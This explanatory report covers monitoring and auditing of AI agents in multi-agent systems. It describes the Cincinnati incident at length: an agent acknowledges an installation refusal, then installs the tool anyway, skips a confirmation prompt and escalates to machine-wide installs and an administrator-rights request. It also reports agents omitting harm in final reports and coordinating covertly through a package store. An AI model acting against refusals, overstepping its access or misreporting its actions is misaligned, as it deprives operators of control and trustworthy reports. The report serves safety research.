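# Monitoring and post-incident auditing of agents in multi-agent AI systems

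## Agents, overseers and the two times at which conduct can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading and changing files, running commands, sending messages or using outside services. Some organisations now run several agents together, and in some of these systems one agent checks the work of another. Checking happens at two broad times. Routine monitoring runs continuously or on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, to catch misconduct that people do not yet know about. A post-incident audit starts once people know that something has gone wrong, and systematically searches for everything the incident changed or harmed and for the reasons it happened.

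### Agents and the links between them

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is its instructions and any other text it has received so far, and proposes a tool call. The call names an operation, such as reading a file or transferring funds, and gives the details. Other software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model proposes its next step. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, points out that approving the program once is not enough, because the sequence of calls isn't fixed in advance. It emerges during the run, partly from text that outsiders wrote, such as retrieved documents.

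In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call a system multi-agent when more than one agent operates in it and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. The most visible link is delegation, in which one agent, often called an orchestrator, splits a task and hands the parts to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Agents can also exchange messages as equals. They can affect each other through shared files or other storage too, sometimes without anyone having planned it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents that were supposed to work alone used a store of software packages to leave each other messages. Deliberately built teams of agents were still rare among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents in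 parallel.

The primary agent is the one that does the work and whose conduct is being checked. An overseeing agent, or overseer, is an AI agent whose job is to review, approve, refuse or correct what another agent does. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and holds final authority over its agents. The same model can serve as primary agent or overseer. An orchestrator that hands out work is not necessarily an overseer, since it may never check how the sub-agents did it. Some overseers can stop a command before it runs, while others can only write a report that somebody may read later.

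### Four moments on one timeline

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automated check inside the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose a monitor, which can be a person, an overseer or a simpler program, could check this at different moments.

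Before the command runs, the monitor can compare it with the request and block it, so nobody loses a branch. Only a check at this point can prevent the harm outright, but the work has to wait for a verdict, and the monitor has to judge the command without seeing what it does.

While the agent is working, the monitor follows its actions as they happen or after a short delay. If the agent deletes branches one at a time and the monitor detects the problem at the fifth, it can save the sixth, but the first five are already gone. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when scoring automated guards. It counts an attack as successful once a single forbidden call has run, because a later block does not undo that call.

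By the time of a scheduled review, perhaps the next morning, the run is over and the reviewer can only limit the damage. The operator may be able to restore deleted files from a backup, and can withdraw the agent's access and warn colleagues before they build on a damaged codebase. How much a late check helps depends on the kind of harm. A password posted in public, for example, stays exposed until somebody replaces it, and anyone who copied it may already have used it.

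An audit begins after a known incident, such as when a colleague complains that her work is missing. It can establish which branches were deleted, by which command and at whose request, and whether the agent did anything else that day that nobody has noticed. It may also stop ongoing harm or help prevent a repetition, but it comes too late to prevent the loss that prompted it. Auditors draw on the transcript and the system state. The transcript is the record of one agent run, with its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The system state is the files, settings, accounts, permissions and data as they stand at a given moment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and notes that developers and deployers may hold material that nobody else can see.

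All the checks before that complaint belong to routine monitoring. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AI providers usually layer these checks. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, and slower classifiers re-examine what the filters flagged. Providers also periodically review the accumulated logs for failures that the real-time checks could not detect. These layers still miss some incidents. The paper cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and that figure excludes incidents that nobody noticed.

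### Instructions and enforced rules

An operator who wants an agent to leave shared branches alone can give it an instruction, which is text that competes with everything else in the model's context. The operator can also set an enforced rule, a restriction applied by software outside the agent, to reject commands that would change those branches, whatever the model proposes. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program around the model enforces permission rules, while written instructions shape only what the model tries to do. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests.

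Instructions still prevent many policy violations. Shang and colleagues sent an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a policy, such as a limit on transfer size. When the agent had not seen the policy, it carried out a forbidden call in more than 98% of these episodes. With the policy in its prompt, the figure fell to between 13% and 15%. The same agent also refused around 9% of legitimate requests.

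*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests an enforced check, in which software compares every proposed tool call with a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and blocks the calls that the policy forbids. Across five models, agents without the check ran at least 33 forbidden calls. Agents with it ran none, and when the software reported which rule they had broken, their success at the tasks did not change significantly. The zero is nearly guaranteed, because the same policy is used to define forbidden calls and to block them. It is more informative that attempts to hijack the agent with malicious instructions succeeded 57.9% of the time without the check and 5.9% with it. The remaining attacks presumably used calls that the policy allowed.

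An enforced rule works only as well as its author describes what it forbids. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. The rule does not catch `git -C . push`, another way of writing the same command. Some policies cannot be described exactly. *From Alignment to Access Control* mentions sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user. No fixed test can define sycophancy, so detecting it requires the fallible judgement of another model.

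An overseer supplies judgement of that sort, and the operator can still have software enforce the verdict. Without software enforcement, the overseer's refusal is just one more instruction to the primary agent. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent at the University of Cincinnati acknowledged a refusal of this kind and then acted against it.

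### Counting hits and false alarms

Three rates describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of misconduct that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Anthropic tested its automated check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, a recall of 83%. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical batch of 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful.

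| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| All actions | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

Recall is 83 out of 100. The false-positive rate is 40 out of 9,900, or 0.4%, and precision is 83 out of 123, or 67%. Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common misconduct is. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 8 correct flags and about 40 wrong ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 17%. Serious misconduct is usually rare, so most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even when its false-positive rate is very low.

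A designer can reduce missed harmful actions by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Anthropic's check has two stages, a quick filter that leans towards blocking and a slower model that reasons about whatever the filter has stopped. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 harmful actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. On the hypothetical batch, that would mean about 840 false alarms and a precision of 10%. The second stage removes most of these false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The miss rates for the filter alone and for the full check are both rough, because they are based on only 52 cases.

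### Why several agents are harder to check

The most obvious reason is volume. Twenty agents that take 500 actions each produce the table's 10,000 actions in one session, along with its 40 false alarms, which someone has to review. People do this badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands while working on a coding task. The experimenters replaced one command with a plainly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But the testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

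Handoffs pose a subtler problem, because whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for, and a sub-agent never sees the user. It sees the orchestrator's instruction where a user's request would normally be. Anthropic observes that every task therefore looks fully authorised to the sub-agent, including one the orchestrator chose itself. Anthropic's check examines the task when it is delegated, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice, and then reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results are returned.

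Agents also pass information on without addressing each other. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans kept telling them it did not exist. A record of who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have helped.

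Agents can also cause harm together when each one's part looks harmless. One office agent might tell a colleague's agent which afternoons an employee is away, and another might mention which clinic sent an invoice. Neither answer reveals much, so a monitor that judges one answer at a time has nothing to flag. But anyone who combines the answers learns something about the employee's health. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and reproduces it in scenarios where no single agent knows enough to reveal the secret.

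Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They add that agents can hide coordination so well in ordinary-looking exchanges that even a monitor with access to every message may not be able to detect it. Auditors face a similar problem with attribution, which means finding which agent and which of its steps caused a failure. Attribution assumes that some step was decisive, but Reid and colleagues describe cases in which the harm came from many individually reasonable actions and no single step was decisive. In those cases, even an auditor with a complete record can trace the harm only to the group of agents as a whole.

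## The University of Cincinnati incident, in which an agent acted against a refusal

In spring 2026 an AI agent in a university epidemiology lab installed software that an overseer had told it six hours earlier to leave alone. The lead researcher stopped it within twelve minutes. The overseer cleaned up part of the damage the next morning, and a fuller search found the rest three days after the incident. Cuadros and Maiga published log excerpts, the agent's instructions and an inventory of the damage, so outsiders can see how much of the damage each check found.

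### The lab's six agents

The Digital Epidemiology Lab at the University of Cincinnati has a lead researcher, eleven other members and fourteen active projects. The primary agent in its multi-agent system ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and handled daily operations and infrastructure. It was always on, and people reached it by text or voice through the messaging app Telegram. The overseer ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed work for quality and also did some engineering. The system also had four specialist agents, for research, writing, analysis and mentoring, which were not involved in the incident.

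The overseer ran only when the lead researcher opened a session with it, and the primary agent had no way to start one. The two agents wrote to each other in shared text files, and the researcher relayed each message to its recipient. A message could take from a few hours to a day to arrive. This arrangement let the researcher read everything the agents told each other.

The primary agent had unrestricted access to the shell, the text interface for running commands on a computer. It could install packages, edit files, browse the web and delegate work. It also had seventeen skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks, such as searching medical literature. No software reviewed its commands before they ran. The only enforced rule described in the account was an ordinary operating system restriction that denied the agent administrator rights.

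The agent's written instructions conflicted. One told it to ask before sending emails or public posts, and before "Anything you're uncertain about." Another read, "Be resourceful before asking. Try to figure it out." Neither instruction was given priority, and neither mentioned installing software.

The lab probably took most of this text from the default files of OpenClaw, the open-source platform on which the primary agent apparently ran. The line about being resourceful also appears in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a default personality file, and OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, a default rules file, has nearly the same "ask first" list. The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use* reports that users created 1.5 million agents with OpenClaw within weeks. If the lab did start from these defaults, many other people were running agents with the same conflict in their instructions.

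The conflict is milder in the default text, though, where being resourceful means reading files and searching before asking a question. That hardly permits changing the machine. But under the rules file, agents can work freely inside their own workspace, and the agent's first two installation commands stayed inside the project. An older default also included an instruction to be "bold" with internal actions such as organising files. OpenClaw has since replaced that line with an instruction to do what the user asks and to check before unrequested outbound actions.

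### A refusal, then the same tool again

The software was Google's Workspace command-line tool, which lets agents work with Gmail, Docs and other Google services. Google released it without official support in the first week of March 2026 (Android Authority, *Google is making Gmail, Docs, and other apps work better with OpenClaw*, 2026). Cuadros and Maiga's paper is from April, so the incident must have happened between the tool's release and the paper's.

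Six hours before the incident, the researcher had shown both agents an enthusiastic social-media thread about the tool. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation." The overseer objected that nobody had done due diligence, that the thread glossed over security and that the lab had no clear need for the tool. The researcher agreed to hold off. The overseer then wrote to the primary agent, "Stand down on [tool] installation," and added that the researcher had decided against it. The primary agent acknowledged the message. The refusal therefore had the authority of both the operator and the overseer, but it existed only as text.

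Later the researcher forwarded a thread about the same tool to the primary agent for discussion, and nobody asked the agent to install anything. The thread's author, addressing human developers, presented the tool as Google's own work, promised "100+ Agent Skills, Right Out of the Box" and included installation commands to copy.

Within two minutes, the agent received a routine end-of-day question asking whether it had any insights from that day. It offered three. The first was that the lab's "operational stack is brittle," and it cited real faults from that day, including a failed morning briefing. The second was that the new tool's skills were the solution, and the third was a compliment to the team's feedback loop. The researcher replied "continué," which in the lab's mix of English and Spanish meant "go on." The agent answered in Spanish that, with the researcher's approval, it would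 proceed to install, and it ran the first command in the same turn, before anyone could reply.

### Twelve minutes

Times in the table count from the moment the researcher forwarded the thread.

| Minute | What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Add the tool's skills to the project | Aborted at a confirmation prompt that the agent could not answer |
| 4 | The same command, with an option that skips the prompt | Installed 107 skills and overwrote the skill registry |
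| 6 | Log in to Google through the tool | Failed, program not found |
| 7 | Install the program for the whole machine | Succeeded |
| 9 | Log in again | Failed, Google's cloud software missing |
| 10 | Install the cloud software with administrator rights | Blocked by the operating system |

Cuadros and Maiga condense these six commands into five steps by merging the two login attempts. The agent responded to each of the first three failures by trying something with more reach. It skipped the confirmation, then installed a program machine-wide, then asked for administrator rights. It never went back to ask the researcher whether it should be doing this.

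At minute 12 the researcher wrote "Wait, what are you installing?" and then "Stop." The agent halted and explained that it had taken "continué" as authorisation. The intervention came too late to prevent most of the damage, because the command that overwrote the registry had run eight minutes earlier, about a minute after the agent's first attempt. The last command in the log had also already failed. The researcher prevented whatever the agent would have tried next. Cuadros and Maiga think it would probably have gone on to set up credentials for email, calendar and cloud services, gaining access it did not have before. They may slightly overstate the change, because their appendix lists calendar and email drafting among the agent's existing skills.

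### What each check found and missed

About 18 hours after the incident, the overseer carried out what the paper calls a routine review. It listed the packages installed for the whole machine, found the Google tool, removed it, and sent the primary agent a formal correction. A "zero tolerance" section on system modifications was added to the agent's core instructions. The agent acknowledged this section, as it had acknowledged the refusal, but no software enforced either instruction.

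The 107 skill directories were still in the project's own folder, so a list of machine-wide packages could not include them. The overseer also missed the damage to the registry, the file the platform uses to track installed skills. It now listed the 107 new skills and none of the lab's original seventeen. Until somebody noticed, the platform could have loaded skills that nobody at the lab had vetted. Finding the new skills required no special technique, because the shell log contained the output of the command at minute 4.

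A forensic review three days after the incident found both problems. The reviewers removed the 107 directories, rebuilt the registry, and confirmed that the files of the seventeen original skills were intact.

| Check | Time after the incident | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's intervention | 12 minutes | An installation in progress | How much the agent had already changed |
| Overseer's review | About 18 hours | One machine-wide package | 107 skill directories and the overwritten registry |
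| Forensic review | 3 days | The directories and the registry | Nothing that the paper reports |

The total damage was modest and repairable: one package, 107 directories and one corrupted file. Cuadros and Maiga report no data loss and no access by outsiders.

The overseer's review was "routine" only in a loose sense. It could not run until the researcher opened a session, and the researcher had known since minute 12 that the agent was installing something. The primary agent had also written to the overseer about the attempt, in a message with the same 18-hour timestamp as the review. Cuadros and Maiga describe the detection as independent, but they don't establish whether the message or the review came first, or whether the researcher mentioned the incident when opening the session. The case is therefore weak evidence that a scheduled check would have caught an installation nobody knew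 about. It is better evidence that such a check can be narrow, because the overseer missed most of the changes even though it may have been tipped off.

### How independent the overseer was

Cuadros and Maiga credit the partial detection to three properties of the overseer. It used a different company's model, worked in a separate context that never contained the forwarded thread, and ran its reviews at a different time from the primary agent. Their appendix adds two more factors. The overseer read raw data instead of the primary agent's summaries, and the researcher could see all messages between the agents.

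Reading raw data is the property most clearly linked to the result. The primary agent's message described a failed installation, so an overseer that relied on it could easily have concluded that there was nothing to remove. This overseer listed the packages itself and found one to remove.

Keeping the agents' contexts separate probably mattered less than the paper suggests. The overseer had not seen the second thread, but earlier that day the researcher had shown it another thread about the same tool, and the overseer had argued against installing it. The primary agent read that first thread too and wanted to install the tool at once. So the two agents disagreed before their contexts diverged in the way the paper emphasises. The different models may explain this, as Cuadros and Maiga propose, because models with different training tend to fail in different ways. But the agents also had different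 jobs, and a single incident cannot show whether the models or the jobs caused the disagreement. The overseer reviewed proposals, which gave it a reason to object that the primary agent, charged with keeping the lab running, did not have.

Working at different times kept the overseer away from the conversation in which the primary agent reasoned its way into the installation, but it also left no overseer running during the critical twelve minutes. The researcher's ability to see messages between agents seems to have contributed little to the stop, because the researcher was talking to the primary agent directly and saw what it was doing.

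### Why the agent acted against the refusal

Cuadros and Maiga call the failure a "directive weighting error." The agent had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install this tool. On their reading, the forwarded thread made the general instruction more salient, and the agent resolved the conflict by acting. They divide the explanation into the conditions that made the failure possible (broad access, conflicting guidelines, a refusal with no enforcement), the context that triggered it (the thread and the ambiguous "continué") and the failure itself. They propose the provisional label "ambient persuasion" for the wider pattern, in which ordinary content that nobody designed as an attack precedes unauthorised action.

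They support this with the order of events. The agent described a problem, presented the tool as its solution, and announced that it was acting with approval, though it had not waited for any. They also coded the thread for six features known from research on human influence, including signs of authority, ease of use and urgency. But they did the coding afterwards, and they acknowledge that most technology announcements have similar features.

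In a later debrief, the primary agent gave an account that closely fits the theory. It wrote that the thread had created "a critical weighting error in my reasoning" and that the tool's benefits seemed to invalidate the earlier order. The debrief does not independently confirm the theory, because the quoted phrase resembles the paper's own label. Either the label came from the agent or the researcher's questions helped shape the agent's answer. Cuadros and Maiga themselves treat the account as a generated narrative and base their argument on the logs. Agents' accounts of their own failures are generally poor evidence. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found that the final message of a newer Gemini model omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

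A simpler explanation is unsafe engineering. The lab gave an agent unrestricted shell access, contradictory guidelines and no installation policy, and relied on a text message to restrain it. Cuadros and Maiga accept that these conditions were probably necessary. But they doubt that access alone predicts the way the agent built its case for the tool, and they note that about two weeks of operation with equivalent access had produced nothing comparable. Two weeks is a short baseline, though. An agent that did something like this once a month on average, at random times, would still have about a 60% chance of going two weeks without an incident.

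Experiments elsewhere favour the engineering explanation. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless requests in environments that contained something the agent should leave alone, such as the only copy of some credentials among files to tidy up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the Cincinnati incident, overstepped in 16.9% of runs in Google's own coding tool. The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing and that completed about as many tasks. These rates come from scenarios with traps built into them, and when people rechecked a sample, they agreed with only 19 of the 25 flags. Still, an agent with broad permissions and no checkpoint oversteps fairly often on ordinary work, without anyone persuading it to.

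Wang and colleagues found something similar when they rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as 108 offline tests and ran five current models on them. Differences in environment and task between the tests accounted for 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models accounted for 2%. The 75% figure is inflated because the tests were designed to cover very different situations, but the result gives little reason to look for the cause in one particular model.

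Cuadros and Maiga's other alternative is that language models are unreliable at keeping to one instruction when another conflicts with it, whatever they have just read. This is close to their own theory. In both, the agent gave the refusal too little priority, and the only difference is whether the forwarded thread contributed. Wang and colleagues found some support for a general weakness, but their results varied widely between models. In eight tests based on incidents where an agent had broken an explicit rule, two OpenAI models never caused the harm, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 23% to 30% of runs. These figures are rough, with only three runs per test, but they suggest that models differ more on explicit rules than they do overall.

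Explicit limits can work well when they appear in the request itself. On 76 paired tasks, Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the request spelled out what it covered and in 15.8% when that passage was missing. The effect was much smaller for the models they checked on the full, more varied set of tasks. The Cincinnati refusal, by contrast, had arrived six hours earlier and through a different channel.

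The refusal may no longer have been in the primary agent's context when the installation began, a possibility Cuadros and Maiga do not examine. Their logs show that the agent acknowledged the refusal, but not that the message was still in context at that point. Wang and colleagues mention an OpenClaw assistant that lost an instruction this way. Its software condensed a long context and dropped the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and the assistant then deleted more than 200 emails. If something similar happened in Cincinnati, the agent did not weigh the refusal against its other instructions at all. It discussed the refusal fluently in the debrief, but that does not show the message was in context earlier, because the researcher had by then asked about it.

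### What one case can establish

The case shows that an agent can acknowledge a refusal backed by its operator and then act against it within hours, with no attacker involved. It also shows that an overseer can review the aftermath and miss most of the damage. From this single example, Cuadros and Maiga claim little more than that such failures can happen. They explicitly leave open how often such failures occur, whether they depend on the model, and whether the thread caused this one or merely coincided with the agent's existing interest in the tool, which it had wanted to install six hours earlier.

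The absence of an attacker is not unusual. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. In 7 of the 72, the agent defied an explicit rule. More often, it acted on the wrong target (23 incidents) or took a drastic step that no check limited (21). The catalogue contains only incidents that became public, so these counts reflect which failures people report more than how often each kind happens.

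The Cincinnati incident happened only once, so settling its cause would take a comparison. Wang and colleagues have a good method for this. They build two copies of an incident that differ only in the suspected cause and run agents repeatedly in both. In one well-known case, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database, and the report blamed a setup in which development work shared that database. When the researchers recreated the incident, current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with a shared database and in none of 15 runs with a temporary one. For Cincinnati, the obvious pair would keep the guidelines, the refusal and the conversation the same and remove only the forwarded thread. A second pair could repeat the refusal just before the word "continué" to test whether the agent had lost track of it.

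Cuadros also built and operated the system and took part in the incident, evidently as the lead researcher in the account. The paper declares this conflict of interest. Most of the timeline rests on logs, so the conflict matters most for claims the logs can't settle. One such claim is that "continué" meant "keep talking". The researcher is best placed to judge this, since it depends on the researcher's own habits of speech, but also has an interest in not having approved the installation. The conflict also bears on the choice of explanation, because a theory about how the agent weighed its instructions reflects better on the system's builder than one about missing safeguards. However, the paper discusses the missing safeguards at length and recommends enforced rules as the remedy.

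The published record is still better than most. Wang and colleagues complain that reports seldom include the model version, the instructions or the conversation before the harmful step. Cuadros and Maiga supply much of this. They print only excerpts of the forwarded thread, which is the main gap for anyone who wants to rerun the incident, but they offer the unredacted material on reasonable request.

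## What an overseeing agent can detect

The Cincinnati overseer missed 107 skill directories because it checked only the list of packages installed for the whole machine. A more capable model reading the same list would have missed them too. Detection therefore depends first on what material the overseer receives, then on how it scores that material and what it reports.

### The parts of a monitor

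In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session after it ends, checks the agent's tool use and reasoning for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and passes suspicious sessions to people (Tarre 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). According to Blockchain News, the monitor works from the full conversation, rates each case by severity and finishes within 30 minutes of the session's end.

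Scoring can be done by a rule, a classifier or a general language model. A rule checks a precise yes-or-no condition, such as whether the agent has permission to use a particular tool. A classifier, which is a model trained to make one narrow judgement, returns a number, and the designer chooses the threshold above which a score is flagged. A general language model acting as judge reads a written policy alongside the record and explains its verdict, which makes it more flexible than a rule but slower and more expensive.

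Designers also have to decide how much of an agent's activity a monitor scores at once. Scoring single tool calls is enough to catch an agent about to delete a database, but not one that drifts away from its task over hundreds of steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and then added monitoring of whole trajectories, the complete sequences of an agent's steps.

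A monitor can output only a verdict, which is enough for software to block an action. A person investigating the flag needs more detail, ideally which step went wrong, which agent was responsible and why. A monitor can correctly detect a problem but get these details wrong, so a score for identifying the exact step will be lower than a score for detecting a problem at all.

Large operators chain several monitors together. The layers in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) begin with activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it runs. The later layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Presumably the layers that use fewer resources select what the others examine, as in Anthropic's two-stage check.

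### What each input reveals and hides

An overseer most often works from messages between agents, tool calls, written reasoning and system state. The Cincinnati incident left traces in most of these, and the traces differ considerably.

A monitor that read only the messages between the agents would have concluded that the matter was settled, because the primary agent had acknowledged the refusal. Messages contain only what one agent tells another, but they are still the natural place to catch a bad handoff or a false claim, such as the AI Village's invented contact list, before anyone acts on it.

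Tool calls are harder to dispute. The Cincinnati shell log contained every command and its output. But a tool call doesn't include its justification. A command that installs a package looks the same whether the user asked for it or forbade it. In Cincinnati, the prohibition and the command were in different files, so a monitor would have needed both to recognise a violation. A call can also start a program that does many further things, none of which appear in the call.

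Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is the text a model produces before it acts. It can show an overseer why an agent is taking an action, sometimes early enough to intervene. For example, if an agent writes "the user said go on, so I have approval to install", the overseer can see that it misread the user, which the install command alone would not show. Reasoning also helps distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations. However, the model may omit the relevant thought or write a plausible argument for something it should not do.

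System state shows the effects of agents' actions without relying on any agent's account of them. A reviewer who checked it would have found both the skill directories and the overwritten registry, whichever agent had caused them. But system state shows only the present, so without an earlier copy for comparison, a reviewer may not be able to tell a new file from an old one. A file that an agent changed and then restored between two checks looks untouched, and data that an agent copied and sent elsewhere may leave no trace on the machine. System state is also very large, so a reviewer has to choose where to look, and the Cincinnati overseer chose wrongly.

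| Input | Reveals | Hides | In the Cincinnati incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Requests, refusals, false claims passed on | Anything an agent does without mentioning it | A refusal, an acknowledgement, and later a report of a failed installation |
| Tool calls | Actions and their immediate results | Whether anyone authorised them, and what a started program does next | All six commands and the list of new skills |
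| Written reasoning | Intentions and misreadings, sometimes before the action | Whatever the model does not write down | Might have exposed the reading of "continué" as approval |
| System state | Lasting effects, whatever their cause | Who caused them and why, and effects that leave no trace | The package, the directories and the damaged registry |

These gaps are a good argument for combining inputs. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an overseer that attaches context to every event it collects. This context includes the agent's current permissions, active tools, memory contents, and past interactions and violations. A similar overseer in Cincinnati could have received the installation command together with the refusal. But the added context gives the overseer more to read for each decision, and the overseer can still judge wrongly because an agent or an outsider can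 mislead it.

### Watching the pattern of interactions

The simplest way to monitor several agents is to monitor each one separately. This works when one agent does something that is wrong by itself, but not when the agents' actions are harmful only in combination, as with the two office agents' answers about an employee. To try to detect such combinations, He and colleagues at Visa and George Mason University have the overseer model the whole system as a graph.

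The overseer represents the system as a graph. Each agent or tool is a node (a point), and each message or tool call is an edge (an arrow between nodes) with a time stamp and its content attached. Before the system runs, the overseer draws a static graph of every interaction the design permits. During the run, it draws a second graph of the interactions that actually happen, and it can compare the two.

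The overseer looks for anomalies in nodes (agents and tools), edges (interactions between them) and paths (chains of edges). A node is anomalous if an agent departs from its role, for example by using a tool outside its permissions, or if a tool returns something it shouldn't. An edge is anomalous if the interaction itself is suspect, for example if a message changes a task's parameters without authority. A path can be suspicious even when every node and edge on it looks acceptable. He et al. call a path that matches a known pattern of harm an attack path.

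The method runs in this order:

1. The overseer reads the system's specifications, including each agent's role and tools, and builds the static graph.
2. A language model drafts a catalogue of normal and abnormal behaviour for each agent. Treating every unpredicted path as an attack would produce too many false alarms, so the model infers likely attack paths from the agents' abilities and permissions and from known weaknesses of similar designs.
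3. Security experts correct the catalogue and add rules of their own, such as limits on what the orchestrator may reach.
4. Once the agents are working, software hooks collect their messages and tool calls in near real time, and the overseer turns these into nodes and edges.
5. Smaller models check each node and edge. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 looks for attempts to break a model's restrictions and for tool calls that the model has made up. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guard, looks for malicious instructions passing between nodes.
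6. The overseer compares the paths with its library of attack paths. If one matches, it repeats the node and edge checks on that path with a lower threshold.
7. It reports the path together with any anomalies on it. If it finds a suspicious path with no anomalies, it leaves the decision to a person.

Step 6 makes sense because precision depends on how common misconduct is. On a path that already resembles an attack, misconduct is presumably more common, so a larger share of the extra flags will be correct.

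He and colleagues tested the overseer on an email assistant in which one agent classifies incoming mail, another summarises it and a third writes replies. In the first attack, a malicious email gets the classifier to pass it to the replying agent, which then sends false information in the user's name. The overseer caught this. But He and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate automatic reply takes the same path from the inbox through the classifier and the replying agent to the outbox, so the overseer could not tell the two apart by the shape of the graph. It had to notice that the email contained instructions, that the reply copied its content and that the recipient's address was unauthorised. A good monitor of single messages might also have made these content checks.

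The second attack on the assistant targeted the user's calendar. The evidence was again in particular edges, such as the replying agent's requests for task details that its job did not require.

The graph probably contributed more in the other case study, Magentic-One, a general-purpose Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that read files, browse the web and run code. The attack was a request that looked like a summarising task but contained code for sending data out. The orchestrator forwarded it without proper checks, and the code-running agent executed it. The overseer reconstructed the whole chain, from the ambiguous request through the orchestrator's mistake to the execution. A monitor of the code-running agent alone might have flagged the execution, but would have attributed the fault to that agent, which was following the orchestrator's instructions.

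How much a graph helps also depends on how the system is structured. If agents always act in a fixed order, any departure from that order stands out, although small errors can still accumulate from one round to the next. If an orchestrator chooses the order as it goes, each run is different, so the overseer also has to judge whether the orchestrator's plan was reasonable. If agents share memory, one can write a misleading entry that does no damage until another relies on it several rounds later, so the overseer has to track changes to the memory as well as the messages.

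These case studies show that the approach can work, but not how often it would. He and colleagues generated the email traces themselves and had already worked out the system's likely attack paths, so the overseer was well prepared for the attacks it faced. They list tests on larger benchmarks as future work. They also assume that nobody has compromised the overseer or the infrastructure it runs on.

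A more basic limitation is that the overseer maps connections only where the designers have put hooks. If an overseer's map had contained only the intended channels, OpenAI's agents would have appeared to be working separately while they exchanged messages through the package store.

### Naming the decisive error during a run

Most research on attribution starts from a finished run that is known to have failed. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The paper calls it online auditing, but it counts as monitoring in this report because it takes place during the run. After every step, a monitor receives the record so far and must either let the run continue or raise an alarm that names the decisive error and the agent that made it. The monitor does not know what will happen next or whether the run will fail.

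The decisive error is the earliest step at which a correction would have made success possible. Suppose a search agent returns the wrong town at step 3, a manager accepts it at step 4, and the system gives a wrong answer at step 8. Step 3 is the decisive error, and the search agent is responsible, if a correct search result there could have led to the right answer and no change at an earlier step could have.

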